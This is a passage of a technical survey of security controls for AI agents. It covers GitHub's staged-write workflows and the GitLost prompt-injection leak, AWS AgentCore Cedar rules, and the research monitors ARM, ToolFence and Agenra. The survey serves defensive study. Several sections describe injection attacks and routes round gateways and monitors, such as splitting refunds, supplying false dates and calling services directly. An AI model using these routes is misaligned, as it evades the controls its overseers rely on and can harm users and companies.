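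The firewall's domain list limits which sites the agent can reach, but not what it does there. If a listed site accepts uploads from anyone, the agent can send data to it without staging anything. The workflow author therefore has to consider what each site accepts as well as what the agent needs from it. Package registries and documentation sites are probably fairly safe, while a general file-sharing service would defeat much of the firewall's purpose.

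Tools from MCP servers also run in separate containers. A gateway starts them, and only the gateway has access to their tokens. The standard GitHub server is read-only in this setting, and the gateway blocks any tool that the author has not listed. But if the author connects a custom server that can write to another system and permits its writing tools, its changes would presumably happen immediately, without passing through the staged file.

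The agent also needs access to its language model, which usually requires a key. Another proxy holds the key and forwards the agent's requests to the model. Code in the agent's container can't read the key, but GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't authenticate code inside that container. A malicious program there might still use the model at the owner's expense, up to the default spending cap, which Rojas gives as $10 per run.

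Restricting the file system was harder, because coding agents need compilers and other programs already installed on the machine. In *Under the hood*, GitHub mounts the machine's file system read-only, covers selected directories with empty ones, and confines the agent to that view. The agent can then run the installed programs but can't see what the covered directories contained. In the version that *Security Architecture* describes, the home and temporary directories remain writable.

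Workflow authors can reopen some of these routes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so they depend on each workflow's configuration. A strict mode, on by default, makes the compiler reject write permissions for the agent. But one write permission remains available without any safe output, and it lets a workflow request a short-lived identity token for a cloud provider such as AWS. According to GitHub, this permission can't modify the repository. If the cloud account grants the token's holder a broad role, however, the workflow could change cloud systems outside the staging process.

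An agent that handles text from strangers might save false information in its memory cache, and a more trusted run might later act on it. GitHub divides this cache into four trust levels. A less trusted run can read data from a more trusted one, but its own writes stay on a separate branch. This protection depends on giving each run the correct trust level, and someone who controls the machine could still alter the cache.

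### What the specification guarantees

In *Under the hood*, GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and abuse legitimate ones. *Security Architecture* also covers an attacker who controls an untrusted container and can run any code in it. The threat model excludes attacks on hardware or cryptography, as well as side channels and covert channels, which carry information through effects such as timing.

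The container and firewall deal mostly with unintended channels. Misuse of a legitimate channel is harder to prevent, because a harmful comment and a useful one go through the same tool. The limits and filters reduce the possible damage, but judging whether a comment is appropriate requires understanding what it means. GitHub gives part of that job to the detection agent. This agent normally runs on the same AI engine as the first, so text that fooled one might also fool the other. A different model or a conventional security scanner might make different errors, and GitHub lets workflow authors add scanners.

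The October 2026 specification, a working draft, sets out the properties that an implementation must have. The first concerns the agent's permissions throughout its run:

$$\forall t \in [t_{\text{start}}, t_{\text{end}}]: \text{permissions}(\text{agent}, t) \cap W = \emptyset$$

$W$ is the set of permissions to write to GitHub. The formula means that the agent never has any of them, even briefly. A second property forbids any call to GitHub for a request that fails validation:

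$$\text{valid}(op) = \text{false} \Rightarrow \text{no GitHub call for } op$$

Validation has a fixed order. The software checks the structure of the request, counts requests of that type, cleans the text, filters links, checks the target repository and resolves references to other items. Only then may it call GitHub. For the limits, the specification requires:

$$\text{count}(type) > \text{max}(type) \Rightarrow \text{reject all requests of } type$$

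Other properties require the job to clean all user-provided content before publishing it and to attach a record of the workflow run to everything it creates. Requests may target only the workflow's own repository unless the author lists others.

These are requirements written in mathematical notation. To verify them, GitHub prescribes scans of the compiled workflow, code review and tests. These checks can find violations but can't rule them out the way the machine-checked proofs of Agenra's core can. The guarantees also depend on the operating system's kernel, the container software, the firewall, the gateway and the compiler, which together contain far more code than Anderson's panel would have considered small enough to verify completely. A configuration hash can reveal that somebody altered a workflow after compilation, but someone who controls the source repository can write a new workflow.

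A request is valid if it has the right form, stays within the limits and targets a permitted repository. An injected agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within those rules, which GitHub lists as a remaining risk. Even a perfect implementation would publish a misleading bug report if the detection agent did not flag it.

The privileged job also has to process files edited by an untrusted agent. The specification describes an agent that leaves behind a folder with misleading Git settings, so that the software with the token treats it as a different repository. GitHub's countermeasures include consulting a folder list made at compile time and checking the target repository before any push. The agent still controls the content that the job pushes, so branch protection and code review remain necessary.

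The specification requires an exact name for every additional repository and rules out wildcards, but the current reference page documents patterns that cover a whole organisation and a setting that lets the agent name any repository. An auditor should therefore examine the compiled workflow and what its token can access, since the specification alone may understate which repositories the agent can reach.

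### The costs of waiting

The agent can't use the result of a write during the run. In the bug-fix example, it can run the parser test on its working copy, but it can't open the pull request, wait for the project's full automated checks and then fix any problems they find. The tool returns a success message when it has recorded the request, and an agent could easily think this means the action is finished.

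GitHub has eased this in two ways. An agent can give a planned issue a temporary identifier and use it in a later request, such as a comment on that issue. The write job substitutes the real number once the issue exists. The agent can also make one request depend on another, so that the job skips a closing comment, for example, if the preceding update failed. But if the first request succeeds and the second fails, GitHub doesn't undo the first.

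Neither feature lets the agent look at a result and choose its next step. For that, the author needs a second workflow, which the first can start through another safe output. The second workflow's agent can read what the first one wrote, but the author has to pass on any other information it needs. This design suits work with natural stopping points, such as triage or a nightly report. It seems a poor fit for debugging a deployment, where each action depends on the effect of the last. Some research prototypes instead stage writes in the operating system, below the level of named GitHub operations, which has different tradeoffs.

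Delaying the writes leaves time for human review but doesn't guarantee it. Code changes normally wait a second time, in a pull request that stays open until someone merges it, while a comment or label takes effect as soon as the write job runs. However, GitHub offers an experimental output that merges pull requests automatically once they meet the repository's rules. To require human approval, workflow authors can attach the write jobs to a protected environment, a GitHub feature that can hold a job until a named reviewer responds. GitHub cautions in its reference page that requesting a review doesn't prove that the repository's policy enforces one.

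It is hard to decide how much human review to require. Approving every label soon becomes tedious, and the automation then saves little time. For a workflow that reads only public material and posts one comment, the automatic checks may well be enough. The case for a human reviewer is much stronger when the agent can read private data or when its output can trigger other software.

### GitLost and the leak through a permitted comment

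In July 2026 the security company Noma showed how a legitimate channel could leak private data, in an attack it named GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how the researchers put instructions for the agent in a public issue. The agent read a file from a private repository, and the file's contents appeared in a public comment. The attacker didn't need an account with access to the private repository. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma rated the flaw critical.

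The staging design does little against an attack of this kind. The workflow's author may have permitted the agent to post comments, and one comment is enough for the leak. The text cleaner checks for credentials and suspicious links, but a private document may contain neither. Read-only permission doesn't help either, because a write to a public page can disclose anything the agent has read, and the danger grows as the agent reads more.

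Commentators disagreed about what was at fault. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix the flaw. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes it to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. Both views are partly right. Models remain open to injection, but an agent that answers strangers in public rarely needs access to private repositories. Removing that access would have stopped this leak whatever the model did.

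GitHub had already announced in March that it would add controls based on whether data was public or private, and the October specification includes one. By default, private workflows restrict the flow of data to public destinations. Strict mode prevents authors from turning this restriction off, but outside strict mode they can do so and receive only a warning. It is unclear whether "private workflows" includes those that run in a public repository but can read a private one, the combination that GitLost exploited. Authors who need that combination would be wise to test the restriction on their own workflow with harmless data before relying on it.

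## Default-deny rules on every tool call: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

GitHub's workflows hold every write until the agent has exited. That doesn't suit an agent dealing with a customer, because it needs the result of a refund before it can reply. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents and connecting them to tools, checks each call while the agent is working. Its gateway blocks the call unless a written rule permits it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the policy feature's full release to 3 March 2026, after a preview that began in December 2025.

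Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who is authorised to do what. Cedar is simple enough for software to prove facts about a whole set of rules. But the rules cover only calls that reach the gateway, and permitting one tool can allow an effect that someone meant to prevent by blocking another.

### From a tool call to a decision

Suppose an employee named John uses a customer-service agent that has a refund tool.

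1. John logs in, and the company's identity service issues a signed token that contains his username.
2. He asks the agent to refund an order. The model outputs a call to the refund tool with an amount of 300.
3. The harness sends the call and the token to the gateway.
4. The gateway turns them into a Cedar request with four parts: the principal (John), the action (the refund tool), the resource (this gateway) and the context (the arguments).
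5. The policy engine, which stores the rules, evaluates every rule that applies and returns ALLOW or DENY.
6. On ALLOW, the gateway calls the refund tool. On DENY, it returns an error to the agent, and the tool never receives the call.

The policy engine therefore decides whether to allow a tool call, and the gateway enforces that decision. According to AWS, each rule in an engine applies to every gateway attached to it, as long as the request falls within the rule's scope. A security team can change a limit for many agents without changing any agent's code.

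### The refund rule and five requests

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* works with a rule that lets only John issue refunds, up to a limit. Slightly shortened and rearranged, it looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
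  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John"
};
```

The first word, permit or forbid, sets the rule's effect. The part in round brackets sets its scope, and the part after "when" adds conditions. A tag is a piece of information from the user's token.

If $P$ is the set of permit rules and $F$ the set of forbid rules, the engine's decision on a request $r$ is:

$$\text{ALLOW}(r) \iff (\exists p \in P: p \text{ matches } r) \wedge \neg(\exists f \in F: f \text{ matches } r)$$

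A request fails if no permit matches it or if any forbid does, even if permits also match. Rule order has no effect, because the decision depends only on whether matching rules exist. Many firewalls instead apply the first matching rule, so moving one line in the file can open a port. In Cedar, an exception attached to a forbid only narrows that forbid and never grants permission.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* has another rule that fits the example. It forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old:

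```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

With these two rules in force, the engine decides five requests as follows. The orders are recent unless the table gives an age.

| Request | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
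| John refunds $300 | Yes | No | ALLOW |
| John refunds $700 | No, the amount is too high | No | DENY |
| Maria refunds $300 | No, wrong user | No | DENY |
| John refunds $300 on a 120-day-old order | Yes | Yes | DENY |
| John calls a tool that no rule mentions | No | No | DENY |

The engine refuses Maria's request and the unlisted tool without anyone having to foresee them. If the company later adds a permit for Maria, the 90-day rule will also cover her refunds without needing to be edited.

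The example also contains a small mistake. AWS states the limit as "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so John can't refund exactly $500. This mistake is harmless because John will notice and complain, but nobody would complain about a limit set too high, such as 5,000, until somebody misused it.

### What the model can influence

The rules combine information from the tool call, which the model writes, including all its arguments, and the token, which the identity service writes without the model's involvement. In an example from AWS, a small program runs when an employee logs in and adds the employee's department to the token. If injected text convinces the model that it is working for the head of finance, the token still names the employee who logged in.

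| Input to the rule | Where it comes from | What a misled model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Username | Signed token | Nothing |
| Current time | The service's clock | Nothing |
| Amount | Tool call | Choose any amount below $500 |
| Order date | Tool call | Supply a false date |

The model supplies both the refund amount and the order date. The refund tool pays the amount that the gateway checked, so a false amount can't get around the rule. But a false order date can get a late refund approved, because the rule can read only the call and a few values that the service supplies, and can't look up the order. AWS presents the 90-day rule as a guarantee that the engine will always deny late refunds, but this holds only if the date in the call is true. A safer design would have the refund tool take an order number and find the date in the company's own records.

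A reliable username doesn't show that John wanted the refund. If the agent follows an injected request in an email to refund $300, the call carries John's token and passes both rules. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has written that an agent should have at most its employee's permissions, and that many jobs need fewer. One way to narrow them is to include the number of the customer being served in the token and add a rule that the call must name the same customer. An injected email could still cause a refund, but only to that customer.

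### Blocked tools and hidden tools

In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025), a consultant at the Japanese firm Classmethod, records the message that the gateway produces when it refuses a call: "Tool Execution Denied: Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", followed in brackets by the reason, "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies". This reason means that no rule matched, so the default denial applied. Jinno, in *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, reports that the caller receives an error of type AuthorizeActionException.

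From this message, the agent learns that a rule blocked the call, but not that $499 would have passed. An agent trying to be helpful might test smaller amounts or split $700 into two refunds of $350, each of which would satisfy the rule. AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that Cedar evaluates standard rules against only the current request. Rules that depend on earlier calls need an extension called Dogwood, and a rule set that uses it loses Cedar's formal analysis, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) points out.

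The gateway can also hide tools that the rules would never let a user use. When the agent asks which tools are available, the gateway evaluates the rules with the user and the tool filled in and the arguments left open, a technique called partial evaluation. If the result is DENY for all possible arguments, the gateway leaves the tool off the list. The list for Maria's agent omits the refund tool because the rules would deny her request at any amount. The list for John's agent includes it because a refund below $500 could pass, and the gateway blocks a $700 refund only when the agent requests it.

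Hiding a tool from a model probably prevents most pointless attempts to call it, but the model may still guess a common name such as "process_refund" or read it in a document. AWS's argument that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists is therefore a little too strong. The check at the time of the call has to refuse the remaining attempts, and AgentCore both hides tools and checks calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a similar combination in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Each sub-agent receives a list of only the tools it is allowed to use. This filter is one of five safety layers, and a separate layer handles approval while the agent runs.

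Hiding the refund tool prevents Maria's agent from telling her that the tool exists but she lacks access to it. The agent may instead report that refunds are impossible or try to achieve the same result some other way. GitHub's feature for reporting a missing tool would help.

### Proving things about the rules

Cedar has no loops and its ordinary rules keep no state, so software can translate them into a mathematical formula and reason about every possible request at once. Testing could only sample them. AWS gives examples of four problems that this analysis can find:

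- A rule that can never apply. A permit for refunds requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule permits nothing. Its author probably meant "or".
- A rule that permits everything. A permit for bulk discounts applies if the quantity is at least 100 or if it is below 100.
- Rules that conflict. One rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Since the forbid wins, the permit has no effect.
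- A change that does the opposite of what it seems to do. A discount rule makes an exception for limited-edition products, and the new version applies the exception only to orders above 200 units. The extra condition looks stricter, but it shrinks the exception.

In the last case, an order for 73 limited-edition units fails under the old version and passes under the new one. The analysis compares the sets of requests that the two versions allow and finds $A_{\text{old}} \subsetneq A_{\text{new}}$ for bulk discounts. It reports that action as "more permissive" and refunds, which the change didn't affect, as "equivalent". This is probably the most useful of the four checks for a reviewer, because people often misread exceptions to exceptions.

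AgentCore runs the analysis whenever someone adds a rule. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two stages. The service first checks that the tools and arguments in the rule exist on an attached gateway, and rejects a rule that names a nonexistent tool. This matters most for forbid rules, because one with a misspelt tool name would silently never match. The service then analyses the new rule alongside all the existing ones and rejects the rule if it finds a problem. This second stage is on by default, but administrators can turn it off.

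None of these checks shows whether a rule matches what the company wants. The refund rule that excludes exactly $500 passes all of them, and so would one with a limit of $5,000. Comparing versions would show that the higher limit allows more requests, but a person has to decide whether that was the intention. The proofs also cover only the rules, not the gateway's own software or what a refund tool does after it receives a permitted call.

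Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model write it in Cedar. The service checks the result against the available tools, runs the analysis, and uses any errors to guide corrections. AWS reports that this loop makes the generated rules much more accurate but gives no figures. Using a model to write rules is less risky than using one to judge each call, because the output is fixed text that somebody can read before it takes effect. But a model could easily turn "up to $500" into "below 500", as the person who wrote AWS's example did, and the analysis would not flag the mistake.

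### Log-only trials

A logically sound set of rules can still block work that nobody remembered to permit, so AWS lets administrators evaluate rules on live traffic without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two ways to do this. Administrators can put the whole engine into log-only mode, so that it records its decisions but the gateway blocks nothing, or they can put a single rule into log-only mode while the others stay in force.

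For a single rule, the engine also counts the requests that would have been decided differently if the rule had been enforced. AWS advises watching this count over a representative period. If it stays at zero, the rule would not have blocked any of that traffic, and an administrator can activate it by changing one setting. Log-only mode also helps in choosing thresholds for rules that depend on a classifier's score, such as a filter for violent content, because it shows what scores normal traffic produces.

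The count can mislead when a company tries out several rules together, because the engine tests each log-only rule separately against the active ones. For example, a company might test a permit for store credits alongside a forbid on credits above $50. No active rule permits credits, so the engine already refuses them all, and the forbid appears to change nothing. Once the permit becomes active, the forbid would make a difference for credits above $50, which its earlier count of zero didn't show.

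Kanno tested the engine in log-only mode with a rule that limited refunds to $1,000, sending one request for $500 and one for $2,000. Both refunds went through, and their ordinary log entries differed only in the amounts. Only the trace, a more detailed record that Kanno had to enable separately, contained the DENY. Someone who forgot to switch the engine back after a trial could have a full set of active rules and no protection, because the engine's setting overrides the setting of each rule in it.

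An engine-wide trial also can't show what the agent would try instead after a refusal, because the agent is never refused. It would be sensible to then enforce the rules for a while on a test system, where an unexpected action can't do much damage.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

AWS calls the gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent" and says in the same article that enforcement covers all tool traffic routed through it. The claim therefore depends heavily on tool traffic being routed through the gateway.

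The claim seems right for traffic that does go through. The model can't edit its user's token, and its arguments for an exception don't affect the engine's decisions. The agent must also have no permission to change the rules. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* recommends separate roles for running the gateway and for managing it, and an agent should hold neither.

The condition fails if the agent has any other way to act. Suppose the customer-service agent's harness also includes a shell, and the refund service accepts a key stored on the same machine. A program started from that shell could use the key to contact the refund service directly. The gateway would receive no request, so the engine's default-deny rule would not apply and the log would not record the refund.

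The most direct remedy is for the refund service to reject requests that don't come from the gateway, much as AWS and Kubernetes reject changes from outside He and Yu's broker. AWS gives similar advice about data access. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which each request carries the employee's identity, and the database or Salesforce account behind the agent, rather than the agent, controls what that employee can see. If an agent working for a salesperson requests invoices, the database rejects the request. The document search in the example is weaker because it filters results by department within the application, and AWS recommends separate document stores where a company needs stricter isolation.

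Greenlight, a newer AWS service, deals more directly with routes that bypass the gateway. It has been in preview since the start of December 2026 and denies network destinations as well as tools by default, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). It can deploy its rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, and its analysis looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. If the company runs the agent's shell in such a sandbox and nobody has approved the refund service as a destination, a direct connection to that service should fail.

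Routes outside AWS are harder to close. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have agents on several clouds and platforms and will need to govern them together. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved this problem. She also advised customers to seek independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security controls. For a gateway, as for He and Yu's broker, that assurance ought to include an attempt to bypass it and make a change.

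### Rules on tools and rules on effects

Even when every call passes through the gateway, a rule that names one tool doesn't apply to another tool with the same effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar system sends that person an invitation containing the meeting's details, so information leaves the company without triggering the email rule.

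Default deny reduces this problem, because AgentCore would block the calendar tool unless someone had permitted it. But an office assistant needs a calendar, and whoever wrote the permit for it was probably thinking about meetings, not about sending information to outsiders. Default deny can't help when a legitimate permit allows the call.

Tallam proposes writing rules about capabilities, meaning the kinds of effect that an action needs permission to cause. The system first works out which capabilities a proposed call requires. Emails and meeting invitations to outsiders both require the capability to transmit information externally, so a single rule on that capability sends both to a person for approval. If the company later connects a file-sharing tool, the rule covers it once somebody labels it correctly.

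One of the "five planes", the reasoning plane, makes this decision based on the agent's plan, the people and agents it is acting for, and what has happened in the session. The other four enforce the decision through the company's existing controls over networks, identities, machines and data. For example, the identity system can issue a temporary credential that doesn't allow the agent to send data externally. That restriction applies to any tool the agent uses with the credential, whereas the gateway's rule applies only to the tool it names.

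Capabilities also limit delegation. If John delegates a task to one agent and that agent delegates part of it to another, the last agent may use only what every link in the chain allows:

$$K^* = K_{\text{John}} \cap K_{\text{agent 1}} \cap K_{\text{agent 2}}$$

Labelling the tools is difficult. An invitation sends data outside the organisation only if it goes to someone external, so the label has to depend on the arguments as well as the tool, and somebody has to work out how for each tool. If a tool is missing the label for an effect, no rule about that effect applies to it. A shell could need almost any capability, depending on the command, so labelling it raises the same problem as approving it.

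Tallam applies the approach to a support agent whose refunds need approval above a certain amount. The agent could avoid approval by issuing several small credits, each below the limit. Tallam's design prevents this by having a person review every action that pays out value, but the limit was meant to let small payments through without review. To keep that exemption, the system would need to track a running total.

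Tallam supports the architecture mostly by argument, stating its central guarantees precisely but not proving them formally. The walkthroughs of email, banking and support agents are worked examples. A reference implementation of the policy core enforced the delegation rule in every trial and made decisions in microseconds. These trials don't show whether companies can label their tools accurately, and Tallam hasn't yet tested the complete system on a live agent benchmark.

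An AgentCore administrator can get part of the benefit today. One Cedar rule can cover several tools, and conditions on the arguments can limit the calendar tool to attendees inside the company. This is reasonable for a dozen tools with clear effects, but it seems much less realistic for hundreds, because somebody would have to review the list whenever a supplier adds a feature.

### Writing and maintaining permits

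With default deny, an agent can do nothing until somebody writes permits for it. A company with 40 tools and five kinds of employee has up to 200 combinations to consider before it sets any limits on arguments. Rules based on job roles can cover many of these, but someone who understands the business still has to decide what each role needs. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-audit software and plans to use Greenlight, has to follow thousands of policies that government agencies, investors and banks impose on lenders.

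Set-up can also fail, because the gateway's own role needs three permissions before it can consult the engine. AWS warns that without them the gateway denies every tool call, even those the rules permit, and that its command-line tool doesn't add them automatically. Jinno met a related error when attaching an engine to an existing gateway. The absence of one of these permissions can also go unnoticed in log-only mode and cause trouble only when enforcement begins. Denying every call takes the agent out of service, and an administrator under pressure may be tempted to return the engine to log-only mode, which restores service but removes the protection.

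Permits also tend to become too broad, because users complain about missing permissions but not about excessive ones, and an administrator who responds only to complaints will keep widening the rules. AWS's analysis catches a permit that allows everything, but not one with a limit ten times too high. AWS separates the right to write rules for one gateway from the right to write rules for all of them, which limits how far a hurried change can spread. A scheduled review of permits that no agent has used recently would probably do more to keep permissions narrow.

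Greenlight is meant to reduce the work by having a language model draft rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Before accepting a change, administrators can see which recorded calls it would block. After deployment, the service can propose updates based on recent activity, which a person must approve.

Drafting rules from logs should save a lot of typing, but logs include calls that agents should never have made, and rules fitted to them would permit those calls again. Logs also contain few examples of rare but legitimate work, such as a year-end correction, which the new rules might then block. Procedures and standards are a better guide to what the company wants, though they are often vague about individual tools. The reviewer has to reconcile them with the logs, which probably takes longer than writing the Cedar rules.

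## Authorization that takes earlier calls into account: ARM, ToolFence and Agenra

Suppose an AI office assistant has permission to read the company's confidential files and to send email. An injected instruction makes it read a sales forecast and then email the contents to an outsider. AgentCore's standard Cedar rules check one request at a time, so they permit both calls. Neither call is wrong by itself, and the forecast would not leak if the email were sent before the read.

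An assistant that deals with customers has to email people outside the company, so an administrator can't limit it to internal addresses. The simplest rule that takes earlier calls into account would refuse all outside email once the agent has read a confidential file. Silverlock's design similarly withdraws the support tool from an agent that has read protected data. Such a rule stops the leak, but it also stops the agent from telling a customer a delivery date later in the same session. To refuse the email that leaks data and permit the one about delivery, the check needs a record of what information went into each. Three research designs from 2026 keep such records in different ways.

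### ARM: tracing data and refusals

ARM, the Agentic Reference Monitor, is a proxy between an agent and its tools. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes how it records a session as a graph. Edges link each tool result to the call that produced it and to every later call that used it. Each piece of data has one of five trust levels. System instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages, trusted tools, untrusted tools and tool descriptions. A call $c$ gets the lowest level among all the data $d$ that led to it:

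$$\text{trust}(c) = \min_{d \,\in\, \text{ancestors}(c)} \text{trust}(d)$$

By default, ARM blocks a call whose level is below that of a trusted tool. In one test scenario, an agent reads an outside email asking for a bank transfer, has a formatting tool summarise it, and tries to send the summary to the finance department. The summary's immediate source is the formatting tool, but the graph leads back to the outside email, so ARM blocks the call. ARM can also give the fields of one record different levels, for example by marking a contact's name as trusted but not the email address.

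These levels measure trust, not secrecy. The sales forecast probably comes from a trusted internal store, so its level is high enough for it to be used in an email. ARM's graph would stop that leak only if something else in the call, such as the recipient's address, came from an untrusted source. The algorithm also assumes that it is given a list of the call's inputs, which is hard to produce when a model paraphrases what it has read.

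ARM's most unusual feature is how it handles refusals, because a refusal can leak information. If the error for a protected record differs from the error for a missing one, the agent can infer that the record exists, and injected text can make the agent reveal this in a later, permitted message. No data from the record reached the agent, so tracing data doesn't detect the leak. Chinaei calls this causality laundering.

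ARM adds each refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next call, which it then refuses as well. Nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the model, so ARM is designed as if it did. This could block legitimate calls, because an agent's next attempt after a refusal is often legitimate. If implemented exactly as published, the algorithm would lock the agent out, because each refusal would cause the next. Chinaei warns that delayed leaks can get through, which suggests that the prototype is less strict. A less disruptive partial remedy would be to return the same error whether or not the record exists.

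Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attack scenarios, one for each feature of the graph. ARM blocked all three. The baseline, which checks only whether each argument appeared earlier in the session, blocked none, but every scenario was built around something the baseline lacks. Each check took less than a millisecond. Chinaei ran no live model or standard benchmark, so there are no figures for task completion or for how often ARM refuses harmless calls. The rate of mistaken refusals matters more here because the design treats every refusal as suspicious.

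### ToolFence: one payment to one recipient

In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a separate language model turns the user's request into a set of narrow authorizations before the agent reads any outside content. This model receives only the request and operator-controlled tool descriptions, so injected text can't influence it at this stage.

If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the resulting authorization fixes the tool, both sensitive arguments and the number of uses:

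$$\gamma = (\text{send\_money},\ \text{recipient} = \text{BillPay},\ \text{amount} = 100,\ \text{uses} = 1)$$

The agent then reads a tool result containing an instruction to pay Mallory instead. An ordinary program, not a model, compares each proposed call with the authorization:

| Proposed call | Do the values match? | Uses left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Mallory $100 | No, wrong recipient | 1 | Refuse |
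| Pay BillPay $100 | Yes | 1 | Allow |
| Pay BillPay $100 again | Yes | 0 | Refuse |

The payment to Mallory uses the right tool and the right amount, so a list of permitted tools or a spending limit would let it through. ToolFence reserves the single use before it sends the payment. It restores the use only after confirming that the payment did not happen, so the use stays reserved if the outcome is unknown.

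Users often don't state the values themselves. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay whatever a particular bill says. The authorization then specifies that bill as the only acceptable source for the recipient, and an account number from anywhere else fails the check. An attacker who can edit the bill would still succeed, because the false account number would come from the accepted source.

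If the first set of authorizations omits a step that the task needs, another isolated model reviews the missing permission. It receives the user's request and the source of each argument, but not its proposed value, and is instructed to refuse when unsure. If it approves, the agent has to propose the call again, and the ordinary program checks the actual values.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks with four models. AgentDojo places injected instructions in simulated workplaces, such as a bank or a Slack workspace, while AgentLAB spreads each attack over several documents that the agent reads in turn. The table gives results for Qwen3-max, with three of the other defences for comparison. PromptArmor uses a language model to remove suspected injections. AttriGuard reruns the agent with the influence of untrusted text reduced and checks whether it still makes the same call.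 CaMeL turns the request into a program and tracks the source of every value in it.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentLAB: attacks that succeed | AgentLAB: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 55.2% | 76.3% | 35.1% |
| PromptArmor | 0.8% | 61.4% | 60.3% | 41.1% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 55.3% | 38.1% | 42.4% |
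| CaMeL | 0.0% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 32.3% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 50.3% |

On the same model, ToolFence cut successful attacks from 40.2% to 4.2% on ASB, which includes false entries in the agent's memory, and from 38.1% to 6.1% on MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, the average run took 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, 6.3 with no defence, 9.5 with PromptArmor and 81.7 with CaMeL.

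When ToolFence stopped checking argument values, the share of attacks that succeeded on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the reviewer, successful attacks stayed rare, but task completion fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an undefended agent. A fixed set of authorizations is therefore too rigid for many of these tasks.

The zero on AgentDojo is limited evidence for ToolFence, because two other defences also reached it and the attacks were standard templates not adapted to ToolFence. AgentLAB's attacks were also fixed in advance, yet between 20% and 38% of them succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewer may then approve it.

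In a separate test, ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate proposals and refused all but five of 285 unauthorized ones. Those five came from a single task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from can't help when the attacker has already misled the user, because the value then comes from the user.

### Agenra: labels, origins and quotas

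ToolFence leaves the authorizations to a language model, whereas *Agenra* has developers write them in a policy language. Its main example is a more demanding version of the sales-forecast problem. An agent must take the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and email her the result once. The policy contains four kinds of rule:

- Labels: the report is Confidential, and a value made from several others gets the highest sensitivity among them. Only Public data may go to the mail tool. A trusted function named Sanitize selects the approved fields and labels its output Public.
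- Origins: the body of the email must be an output of Sanitize.
- Recipient: the address must equal the one that a designated directory lookup returned.
- Quota: the agent may send one email. A failed attempt uses up the quota, unlike in ToolFence.

The agent refers to stored values by identifier instead of retyping them, so the monitor can tell exactly which data a call uses. ARM's algorithm has to assume this is already known. The drawback is that the agent can't write the email in its own words. If it tries to send the raw report, or a mixture of the report and public text, the content is labeled Confidential and the monitor refuses the call.

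When permissions with quotas overlap, widening one can unexpectedly block a legitimate task and allow a harmful one. Suppose the first permission allows one deletion of file B and the second allows one deletion of file A, so the agent can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the widened one, and the agent can't delete B afterwards. It can instead delete A a second time, because the second permission is still unused.

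*Agenra* therefore includes a check that a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. The researchers tested it on 51 revisions they wrote, and it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that blocked one. The check took about a tenth of a second. A revision that passes can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota to two would pass because it preserves every old sequence.

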